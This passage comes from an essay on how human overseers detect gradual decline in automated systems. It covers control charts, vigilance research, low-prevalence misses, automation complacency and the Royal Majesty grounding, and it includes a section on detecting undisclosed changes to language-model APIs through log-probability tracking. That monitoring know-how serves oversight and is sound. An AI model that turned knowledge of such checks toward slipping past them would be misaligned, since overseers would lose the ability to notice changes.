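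Steyvers and Brown explain that the first group relied on outdated evidence while the second reacted to random variation. Their earlier paper, *Prediction and Change Detection*, also found that some people detect too many changes. The evidence for the U-shaped relationship is limited, however, because the published plot shows only about nine people. Someone who guessed erratically would also make large errors and predictions that moved a lot, without inferring any changes.

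In another task, each number came from one of four overlapping bell curves whose centers were two standard deviations apart. After each number, there was a small chance that the source would switch to another curve. The researchers asked participants either which curve had produced the latest number or where the next would fall. In their example, one number from the first curve landed near the center of the second, and both participants predicted that the next number would land there too.

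Steyvers and Brown reproduced most of the differences between people with a model that varied how many possibilities a person tracks at once and how often the person expects changes. Telling an overseer how often the system changes might therefore help, but Massey and Wu's participants had that information on the screen and still gave it too little weight.

### Accumulating evidence of a fault

An observer who adds up small signs of trouble can detect a fault that no single reading reveals. Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, propose that people do something like this in two stages. In the first stage, the observer predicts each reading from the earlier ones. The model makes this prediction with a Kalman filter, which gives new readings more weight when they are more reliable. The residual is the difference between the actual reading and the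 prediction.

In the second stage, the observer adds up the residuals. While the system works normally, positive and negative residuals tend to cancel out. A fault pushes them in one direction, so their total grows until it reaches a limit and the observer reports a failure. Gai and Curry (1977), in *Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing*, tested the model on a more realistic task, in which pilots watched for instrument failures. The model's predictions fit the pilots' performance well.

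Another experiment suggests that people can accumulate evidence. In *Deferred decision in human signal detection*, Swets and Birdsall let observers decide how many observations to make before saying whether a signal was present. The observers seemed able to combine successive observations optimally, although some common training procedures led them to use a less efficient method. They made these observations during one deliberate task, whereas an editor who sees one score a week would have to remember the running total for months unless she wrote it down.

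### Two control charts

A control chart is a written record with a rule for raising an alarm. In the simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, the editor first calculates the average and standard deviation of scores from a period when the tool worked well, here 80 and 4. She then investigates any score more than three standard deviations below the average, which here means below 68. She judges each score alone, so a long series of slightly low scores never triggers an alarm.

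The cumulative sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the shortfalls:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + target − x_t − k)

Here x_t is the latest score and S_t is the running total, which starts at 0. The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from accumulating, and is usually half the drop the editor most wants to catch. For a drop of 4 points, k is 2. The total cannot fall below zero, so a run of excellent scores does not offset a later decline. The editor investigates when S_t exceeds a limit h, here 19.

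With a target of 80, she adds 78 minus the latest score each week. These scores are invented:

| Week | Score | Amount added (78 − score) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 77 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 81 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 79 | −1 | 2 |
| 6 | 73 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 77 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 71 | 7 | 15 |
| 9 | 76 | 2 | 17 |
| 10 | 74 | 4 | 21 |

The total passes 19 in week 10. No score comes near the Shewhart limit of 68, and three of the last six scores are higher than the one before it.

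How long each chart takes on average can be calculated if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. For the Shewhart chart, the average delay is one divided by the chance that a score falls below 68. If the true average drops to 76, that chance is about 2.3% and the delay is 44 weeks. For the cumulative sum, a standard approximation is:

average delay ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

In this formula, d is the drop minus the allowance and b is the limit plus 1.17, all in standard deviations. For a drop to 76, d is 0.5 and b is 5.92, so the delay is about 10 weeks.

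| True average score | Shewhart chart: weeks to an alarm | Cumulative sum: weeks to an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (no change) | 741 | about 730 |
| 78 | 161 | about 35 |
| 76 | 44 | about 10 |
| 72 | 6 | about 4 |
| 68 | 2 | 2 to 3 |

The first row gives the average wait for a false alarm, about 14 years for either chart. The cumulative sum detects a drop of one standard deviation more than four times as fast as the other chart. It has no advantage for very large drops, so the editor could reasonably use both.

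She can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms. If she lowers h from 19 to 12, she will catch a drop to 76 in about six weeks instead of ten, but she will get a false alarm about every 120 weeks.

When scores fall steadily by half a point a week, the cumulative sum has a smaller lead over the Shewhart chart, because the scores keep moving toward the Shewhart limit. The Shewhart chart signals after about 16 weeks on average. Even with no random variation, the cumulative sum would not pass its limit until week 13.

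This works only if the target stays fixed. If the target moved 30% of the way toward the latest score each week, the gap would settle at about 1.7 points during the decline. That is less than the allowance of 2, so the shortfalls would rarely add up to enough to trigger an alarm.

The calculated delays also depend on the scores being independent. If dull source texts arrive in batches, low scores will cluster and cause more false alarms. Statisticians call a series autocorrelated when its neighboring values are related. People struggle with such records too. Speekenbrink, Twyman and Harvey (2012) note in *Change detection under autocorrelation* that human observers are often relatively poor at detecting changes in a series.

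Hospitals often use a simpler tool, the run chart, which is a line graph with a horizontal line at the median. Anhøj and Olesen (2014), in *Run Charts Revisited*, simulated sudden shifts and steady drifts to test several rules for reading these charts. They found it effective to look for an unusually long run on one side of the median, or for unusually few crossings of it. Waiting for many falls in a row would work poorly for the editor, since the score rises in nearly half of all weeks even while clarity declines.

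### Displays that help people see a trend

Anesthetists watch many changing measurements at once, so researchers have tested whether a display of past readings helps them notice changes. Kennedy, Merry and colleagues (2009) ran five simulation studies in which anesthetists indicated when they first noticed a change in each variable. They noticed changes sooner with a graph of past readings than with a table of numbers. They took longer when the screen showed more variables or a shorter vertical axis. The graph had no advantage over a table with the same number of readings, so its benefit may come from showing more history rather than from its form.

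An automatic trend indicator faces the same trade-off as the editor. In a simulation of blood pressure shifting to a new level, an algorithm that waited for four consecutive warning values correctly identified 94.1% of the changes, with an average delay of 140 seconds.

Turning a measurement into a yes-or-no record can also make a trend visible. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature over 80 years, while others saw a graph of whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two kinds of graph.

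| Average rating, from 1 to 10 | Temperature graph | Lake graph |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change on the town | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 |
| Change in how often the lake freezes | 6.4 | 7.5 |

People who saw the lake graph rated the change in temperature higher, although they had not seen any temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, reports a main difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The difference persisted when the researchers added a trendline to the temperature graph and appeared again with records from five real lakes (7.8 compared with 6.7).

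Liu and colleagues then asked a new group whether they saw a changepoint. Of those who saw a lake graph, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The underlying trend was steady in both cases, so neither graph contained a real shift. But the question defined a changepoint as any point with a pronounced deviation from the usual pattern, so some people may have been thinking of a single unusual winter.

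The lake graph made change more striking, but people did not necessarily judge its size more accurately. The rating scale had no correct answer, and the increase in reported changepoints suggests that people were more often wrong about the shape of the change. Feelings about lost ice-skating may also have made the change seem more striking. When the researchers replaced "froze" with a neutral label, the ratings differed only if the trend was unclear. All participants saw the whole record at once, so the results do not show whether a yes-or-no record would help someone who receives one new entry at a time.

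The editor could record whether each release is clear enough to publish, and colleagues might take a run of failures more seriously than a gradual fall in scores. But she should keep the scores too, because they reveal a small decline with fewer samples. A yes-or-no record is most sensitive to such a decline when the pass mark is at the current average, and even then she would need about 57% more samples than with the scores. If the pass mark is far below current quality, almost every release will still pass until most of the decline has happened.

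### Testing whether a language model has changed

Companies sell access to language models over the internet, and customers usually cannot see when a company alters a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces an inexpensive test for such changes. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Some companies report the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the output. The test repeatedly sends the model the letter "x", requests one token each time and records these logarithms.

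The values fluctuate even if the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests affect the calculation. The team therefore averages each token's value within each of two batches of requests and measures how far apart the averages are. To see whether chance could explain the difference, they combine the batches, split them at random many times and count how often the split produces a difference at least as large.

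Chauvin and colleagues tried this on 290 altered versions of five small models. In 91.5% of comparisons, an altered model differed more from the original than the original did from itself, equivalent to 91.5% correct in a two-way choice. The test could detect a single additional training step. Running it hourly would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for an algebra-question test that scored 87.8%.

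The team then monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only if the difference exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and passed a fixed minimum. They had no independent record of when the models changed. Two companies they contacted declined to give details, and two others did not reply.

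The monitoring compared each batch of 24 hourly samples with the batch just before it. With this moving reference, a change spread over many days could escape detection. Chauvin and colleagues mention cumulative sums as a possible improvement. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead uses a fixed reference, comparing the model with samples from an initial stage. Its method is designed to minimize the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

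Neither kind of test shows whether a model has improved or worsened. Chauvin's team cannot tell a new version of a model from a change in the machines that run it, and they recommend investigating more fully after an alarm.

Every control chart has this problem, because it can show a decline only in what someone records. The engineers' chart of writing speed could stay within its limits for years, or show steady improvement, while clarity fell. If the editor saves a sample of each week's rewrites as well as the scores, readers can later score the old samples for a quality nobody had thought to measure. They should read the samples in random order without dates, so that expecting a decline doesn't influence their scores.

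## Vigilance decrement and rare signals

A reader who scores a year of saved rewrites has to stay attentive through hundreds of pages, most of which contain nothing wrong. When people watch for occasional signals over a long period, they detect fewer of them or respond more slowly as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in a short session (the low-prevalence effect).

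### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircraft patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and observers on board watched radar screens for the faint blips that indicated a submarine. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the observers missed more blips as a watch went on, despite long training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

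Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face. As *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes it, a black pointer moved around the face in short, equal steps, and for two hours participants responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. In his results, published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly.

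The share of signals people miss varies with the task. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces detection curves from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. One curve falls from about 85% to 75%. The other two start near 70% and end just above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after 120.

The vigilance decrement is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. In very demanding tasks, it can begin within the first few minutes. *Predicting Human Performance III*, an older technical report, called the loss small and attributed larger losses with moving displays to tired eyes.

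### Tasks that produce a decrement

Much of the research distinguishes tasks by whether observers have to remember what a normal event is like. In a simultaneous task, such as detecting a tone hidden in a burst of noise, everything they need is present at once. In a successive task, such as detecting a tone slightly louder than usual, they compare each event with a remembered standard. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman gave listeners both tasks, with either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Hits and false alarms fell over 45 minutes in every condition, but sensitivity (d′) fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

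See and colleagues tested this pattern in a 1995 meta-analysis, which Klein and Feltmate describe in detail. The meta-analysis covered 138 conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992 that reported a measure of sensitivity. The effect size was the drop in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last, divided by a measure of random variation, and it averaged 0.71. The table shows the types of task with at least seven conditions.

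| Task | Event rate | What observers judged | Conditions | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | Physical features | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | High | Physical features | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Letters, digits or other symbols | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Physical features | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | High | Physical features | 45 | 0.72 |

See and colleagues concluded that observers lose sensitivity in many more situations than Parasuraman had thought. The table supports this conclusion, since sensitivity falls as much in simultaneous tasks as in successive ones. The effect size of 0.71 is the drop in sensitivity divided by random variation, not a fall of 0.71 in d′. Because that variation leaves out stable differences between people, a modest drop can look large. In an earlier review of vigilance experiments, John Swets estimated that d′ fell by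 about 20% in studies that found a significant drop.

People detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when the events come at irregular times, because they can't rest between events.

The editor's task is usually successive, because she judges each rewrite against a remembered standard of clarity. But unlike the participants in these experiments, she can control the pace.

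### What declines during a watch

By the ninetieth page, a reader might be worse at telling vague sentences from clear ones, demand more evidence before marking one as vague, or have stopped reading properly. Any of these would lower her hit rate.

Researchers began to apply signal detection theory to vigilance in the early 1960s, and they have disagreed since then about whether observers lose sensitivity over time or only become stricter about reporting signals. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became stricter but no less sensitive. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a clear drop in sensitivity (d′) among people who watched for brief pauses in the steady movement of a clock hand. A meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to settle the matter in favor of a loss of sensitivity.

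Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of this evidence was illusory. A stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms, but observers in many modern vigilance tasks already raise almost no false alarms, so only the hits can fall noticeably. Suppose a reader's true d′ is 4, and she becomes stricter until her hits have dropped from 84% to 69%. Her false-alarm rate drops from 0.13% to 0.02%, but in a block of 100 harmless pages she will probably raise no false alarms at either rate. Because d′ cannot be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers often count half a false alarm, or 0.5%. By that method her d′ appears to fall from 3.6 to 3.1, although her true d′ is still 4.

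To test the argument, Thomson's team asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For another group, some named creatures without four legs. These words produced false alarms and appeared as often as the targets. When the researchers combined all the non-targets, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they compared the targets only with the words for other creatures, the apparent loss disappeared but the stricter criterion remained.

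Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, reply that a floor on false alarms distorts measures of both criterion and sensitivity, so researchers cannot tell from such data which of them changed. They also object that the word task is unsuitable and that Thomson's team ignored much of the earlier research. Klein and Feltmate agree that the team ignored too much of it, and think it is unwarranted to reject sensitivity losses entirely.

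Lapses of attention make the standard measures even harder to interpret. A reader with a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. If her attention lapses on a fifth of the pages and she marks nothing on them, her hit rate falls to 67% and her false-alarm rate to 13%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.6 and a criterion of 0.35. She appears less sensitive and stricter, even though she judges the pages she does read the same way as before.

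Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people say "yes" at each strength. A stricter criterion moves the whole curve toward stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes the curve less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because an inattentive person misses even an obvious signal.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, compared psychometric curves from 99 young adults at the start and end of a visual task. They found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the method to existing data from 553 people who had done a different task. They found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no loss of sensitivity.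 They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had to keep a standard in memory, and that this memory became less precise while perception stayed the same.

If that is correct, the editor is at particular risk, since her work also depends on a remembered standard. But newer evidence casts doubt on that claim. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) asked 356 people to report when the gap between two small marks exceeded a set size. To encourage a loss of sensitivity, the researchers showed the marks in moving visual noise 40 times a minute. Participants adopted a stricter criterion and lapsed more often as the task went on, but the researchers found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. They also reanalyzed an earlier study and attributed its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified statistical model.

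Other recent work mostly agrees. In *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran a replication whose plan they registered before collecting data, and found that a stricter criterion and lapses explained most of the decrement. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) had people judge every image in a continuous stream as short or long, so the researchers could identify failures to respond. People responded "long" less and less often, whether or not "long" was correct, and d′ did not change significantly. Failures to respond also increased but did not account for the shift in criterion.

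The evidence therefore supports a stricter criterion and lapses much better than a loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues' average of 0.71 may partly reflect floor effects in false alarms and lapses that nobody could separate out at the time. So the editor can probably still recognize a vague sentence late in the day if something makes her look at it properly and encourages her to report it.

### Why people stop noticing

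Resource theory holds that attention draws on a limited supply, which a demanding watch uses up faster than the observer can restore it. Consistent with this, people give vigilance tasks high scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental workload (Grier, 2003). Fraulini and colleagues add evidence that blood flow in the brain speeds up when people begin a task and then slows, and that it slows more in successive tasks, which demand more of memory.

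Blood flow might slow because people are trying less hard, not because they have depleted a mental resource. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call was one of the interruptions that restored performance, and it is hard to see how a call could replenish such a resource. McCarley and colleagues (2026) regard their results as a challenge to resource theory because they found no loss of the ability to tell signals from noise.

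An older explanation is that observers have too little to do, so their alertness drops and their minds wander. *Mind-wandering increases in frequency over time during task performance* (2025), a meta-analysis of 68 research reports covering more than 10,000 people, confirms that minds wander more as a task continues, but it does not measure how many signals people detect. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* found, in two studies with 730 participants, that people whose minds wandered more over time also tended to get worse at the task. This is a correlation, so the task might cause both changes.

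The high workload ratings are hard to reconcile with this explanation, and giving people more to do has had inconsistent effects. In experiments with between 6 and 36 sources of signals, people's performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. In another experiment, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal onward.

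In some newer theories, observers keep their mental resources but stop devoting them to the task. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe two versions in *Advances in vigilance research*. In resource-control models, such as the one Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015, people gradually lose control over their attention and it drifts to unrelated thoughts. In opportunity-cost models, people keep weighing the task against other things they could be thinking about. Brosowsky (2020) describes a related account, in which falling motivation leads to both mind-wandering and worse performance.

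Lupiáñez and colleagues cite two sets of experiments in which greater motivation or interest reduced the decline. This supports the motivational theories, but the decline did not disappear, and a resource theorist can reply that motivated people use more of their available resources. Fraulini and colleagues also point out that willingness to attend is difficult to measure. Motivation did not prevent the decline in the wartime observers, who knew the danger of missing a submarine.

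None of these theories explains especially well why people become stricter. A simpler explanation is that they learn how rare the signals are. At first they expect too many signals and say "yes" too often, then they adjust their responses to match the true rate. The psychologist A. Craig found strong support for this account when he analyzed 30 published studies in 1978. Fraulini and colleagues say that he considered the shift a by-product of poor training, which good practice before the watch should prevent.

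Klein and Feltmate think several of these explanations can be true at once, to different degrees in different tasks. The editor's lapses might come from boredom and her stricter criterion from a long series of harmless releases.

### Missing rare targets

If people become stricter because signals are rare, they should miss rare targets even without a long watch. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) tested this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*. People searched simulated X-rays of baggage for tools among overlapping objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

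The effect also appears in vigilance tasks. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun, in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and reported when one was slightly larger. The larger disk appeared on 2% to 36% of trials. When it was more common, people had more hits but also more false alarms, which is consistent with a relaxed criterion.

For someone who wants to make as few errors as possible, this is sensible. If p is the proportion of items that contain a target, her best criterion is:

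c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The value of c is 0 when half of the items contain a target, and it rises when targets are rare because most apparent targets are then false alarms. The table shows the rule's results for a reader with a d′ of 2.

| Faulty pages | Best criterion (c) | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 54% | 2% |
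| 1% | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

This standard is wrong for most inspection work because it treats a false alarm as being as bad as a miss. By this standard, a reader who misses nine out of ten faulty pages is doing her job as well as she can. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, the term inside the brackets should be divided by how many times worse it is. When 1% of pages are faulty, the best criterion would return to 0 if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

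Wolfe's searchers changed much less than you would expect from the table, though their task was different. They could also miss a target by stopping before they reached it, because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner. A reader may skim the last pages of a sample for the same reason.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's breast screening service, slowly enough to keep cancer rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half contained cancer, and missed 12%.

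The large difference suggests that the radiologists could recognize many of the cancers they missed in the clinic. But the second session had few readers, and it differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. For example, a false alarm in a research session would not send a healthy woman for further tests.

This effect is the opposite of the one Levari and colleagues found, in which people's concept of blue widened as blue dots became rare. Feedback may explain part of the difference.

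The low-prevalence effect probably affects the editor more than the vigilance decrement does. A week between releases gives her time to recover from a tiring session, but harmful updates are still rare. After months of approving good releases, she may need a lot of evidence before she objects to one.

### Breaks, feedback and planted targets

Telling people to be especially attentive made no difference in Mackworth's experiments. A half-hour break reduced or eliminated the decrement, and a telephone call could do the same. In a later experiment, people watched a clocklike device while responding to occasional flashes of light. Without interruptions, they detected fewer signals and responded more slowly as time passed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both changes.

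A team reading a year of saved rewrites could therefore work in sessions of 15 or 20 minutes. Each reader should also get the pages in a different order, so that the same release doesn't always come at the end of a session.

Feedback can also reduce the vigilance decrement. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* describes an 18-minute task with ten blocks of 90 trials. Between the first and last blocks, d′ fell by 1.09 times the standard deviation of people's individual changes without feedback, and by 0.40 times with periodic feedback. People given feedback also maintained their hit rate and became less strict about reporting a signal over time than those without it. Because d′ was calculated from hits and false alarms, feedback may have worked partly by preventing lapses.

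Not every kind of feedback has the same effect. The title of the paper on performance-linked visual feedback indicates that people in that study responded more slowly. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, and on an ordinary release nobody can tell the editor whether she was right to approve it.

A stronger signal helps observers without any effort on their part. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which researchers made the sounds louder halfway through a session, and people detected more signals for the rest of it. The editor can get a stronger signal by comparing this week's output with an older page.

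Planted targets address the low-prevalence effect. In threat image projection, software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener responds as usual and then learns that the threat was artificial. The added images make targets more common and give screeners feedback they almost never get from real bags.

In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to make searchers adopt a better criterion, and most failed. Brief retraining periods with frequent targets and full feedback did work, and searchers then kept a good criterion when targets were rare and they received no feedback. Similarly, older vigilance research described in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who train with frequent signals detect more of them later, even if signals have become rare.

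A colleague could do this for the editor by occasionally replacing part of a sample with deliberately vaguer rewrites. If these raised the proportion of faulty pages from 1% to 10%, the reader in the table would miss 54% of faulty pages instead of 90%, but would wrongly flag about 2% of harmless pages instead of 0.05%. This assumes that she cannot tell planted faults from real ones and adjusts fully to the new proportion.

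Planted faults can also be used to estimate how often the overseer catches faults. If the editor catches 24 of 30, her hit rate is probably between 63% and 90%. Her approvals of real releases don't reveal her hit rate, because nobody knows how many harmful updates she let through. But the estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones, and a colleague can plant only faults he has thought of. Practice with muddled pronouns may not help her notice that the tool has begun to leave out reasons.

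### Brief signals and slow drift

Most vigilance signals are brief. An observer who is daydreaming when the pointer makes a double jump has no second chance to see it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people miss fewer signals when the signals last longer, with diminishing gains up to about four seconds. Broadbent reviewed the evidence in 1971 and concluded that detections do not decline at all during a watch if the signal stays in view. None of the experiments described here tested a signal that drifted slowly over a long watch, so applying their results to drift needs to be justified.

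The argument depends on what the overseer uses for comparison. If the editor compares each release with a preserved original, a loss of clarity is like a signal that stays in view. She may overlook it this week, but it will still be there, and larger, next week. Even if she has a 30% chance of a lapse each time, the chance of five lapses in a row is only about 0.2%, provided they are independent. If she compares each release only with the one before it, every small drop is a brief signal that she can notice only in that week's comparison, because by the following week the worse version is her standard.

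A strict criterion also does more harm when she compares neighboring releases than when she compares each release with the original. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each update lowers clarity enough to give a d′ of 0.3, and that these amounts add up. An editor who objects to only one in 2,000 harmless releases would object to a release that is one step worse about once in 700 comparisons. If she compared each release with the original, she would have an even chance of objecting after 11 updates. An editor willing to object to 16% of harmless releases would reach that point after three or four.

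Looking at the original protects the editor fairly well against lapses, but it does not cancel the effect of a strict criterion. In the example, 11 updates would remove more than a quarter of the tool's clarity. Planted faults could make her more willing to object, and she could look at the original at the start of each session, before she spends her first 15 minutes on pages that are probably fine.

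## Supervising automation that seldom fails

Even an alert editor with a good reference has to decide how closely to read. If the writing tool has produced sound rewrites for three years, reading every page carefully can seem like a waste of time.

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because one assumes it is working. The out-of-the-loop problem affects people who have handed a task to a machine and only supervise it. They lose track of what the system is doing, and over months or years they may lose the skill as well, so they are slow to notice a fault and poorly prepared to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect the problem to the irony Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operators are to step in when it fails.

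Complacency and being out of the loop both differ from the vigilance decrement, which develops during a watch and occurs even when no machine shares the work. A complacent overseer may neglect the system from the start of a shift, even when well rested. An overseer who is out of the loop may pay full attention and still not know enough to recognize a fault. A break helps with the vigilance decrement, but it doesn't give either overseer a reason to doubt the machine.

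### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested whether complacency depends on how consistently a machine performs. In their flight simulation, 24 adults used a joystick to keep a target centered and kept two fuel tanks at the right level, while an automatic system monitored four meters for malfunctions and corrected the ones it detected. Participants had ten seconds to catch each malfunction it missed.

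Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For one group, the system's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) for half of these people and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in all eleven later blocks the group with the variable system caught significantly more of the failures than the group with the constant system. The variable-system group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the other group's rate stayed low. During the last 20 minutes, when the automatic system detected nothing, the constant-system group improved but still did not catch up.

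Detection rates did not differ significantly between people whose constant system missed two malfunctions per block and those whose system missed seven. The low-prevalence effect would predict that people overlook a larger share when there are only two, so rarity alone does not explain the result. Each subgroup was small, though, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest difference.

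The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the meters were automated. Both groups heard this, so the instruction cannot explain the difference between them, but it may have encouraged everyone to neglect the meters. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not reliability varied. Complacency in these experiments therefore depended on how people divided their attention among tasks. An editor whose only job is to read rewrites may be less prone to it than one who also answers email and manages three writers.

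### Controlling and monitoring

In a 1979 experiment by the psychologists Wickens and Kessel, people either tracked a moving target by hand or watched an autopilot do it, and reported when the system began to respond differently to the controls. Those who tracked by hand detected these changes faster and were only slightly less accurate. People controlling a system have extra evidence of a change, because a familiar hand movement no longer has its familiar effect. In an experiment published in 1982, practice at controlling a system also made people better at monitoring it.

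The editor could apply this finding by rewriting a few clumsy sentences herself each week before reading the tool's versions. She would then notice which facts and connections a good rewrite has to keep.

Handing a task to a machine for a short time does not seem to harm a person's ability to take it back. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, handed one of them to a machine for ten minutes and then took it back. They performed about as well afterwards as before. They were less good at noticing what the machine did in the meantime. People later reported 50% of the deviations the researchers had built into the automated tracking, 40% in the automated monitoring and 25% in the fuel task. Because they reported from memory, they may have noticed some deviations and forgotten them.

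Supervisors can also fail to respond while looking in the right place. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) asked people to supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automated car did not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed with their eyes on the object. Neither explicit instructions about the system's limits nor reminders to watch the road prevented this. The researchers concluded that drivers need to see the threat and also understand that they must act.

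### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in detail in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

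The ship left Bermuda just after noon on June 9. About 52 minutes later, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from a known starting point, its heading and its speed. It chirped for one second and began to show "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) on a screen about three inches high.

The autopilot did not detect the change. Its makers had expected a receiver without satellites to send blanks or stop sending, but this one kept sending data that were marked invalid yet still labeled as GPS data. The autopilot therefore steered by positions that did not account for the wind and current pushing the ship west-southwest. Over about 34 hours, the error grew to 17 miles, or roughly half a mile an hour.

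An alarm was meant to sound if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 meters from the one the autopilot calculated. But the autopilot also used dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings, so the two estimates drifted together and the alarm did not sound.

The officers had many other chances to discover the error.

| When | Cue | Why it did not lead to a correction |
|---|---|---|
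| From 12:52 p.m. on June 9 | "DR" and "SOL" on the receiver | Officers copied the coordinates without attending to the letters, and no loud alarm sounded |
| Throughout the voyage | A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C | Officers treated it as a backup, and no rule required them to compare it with the GPS |
| About 6:45 p.m. on June 10 | A radar target, probably a buoy marking a wreck | It appeared when and where the chief officer expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lane, and glare hid it from view |
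| About 8:30 p.m. | A yellow light, then high red lights on Nantucket | The second officer acknowledged the lookouts' reports but took no action |
| By 9:45 p.m. | No sign of the lane's second buoy | The GPS showed the ship on course, and the second officer thought the radar might have missed the buoy |
| In the last hour | Water shallow enough to set off the depth alarm | The alarm was still on its harbor setting of 0 meters instead of the usual 3 |
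| About 10:10 p.m. | Blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledged the report but took no action |

The chief officer testified that he had compared the two navigation systems at 5 and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. The error had probably reached about 14 miles by then, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony, and the NTSB concluded that the crew did not deliberately cross-check the two systems. The captain visited the bridge several times and asked about both buoys. The chief officer told him in good faith that the ship had passed the first. The second officer said he had seen the second buoy, but he had not.

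### Which failures were perceptual

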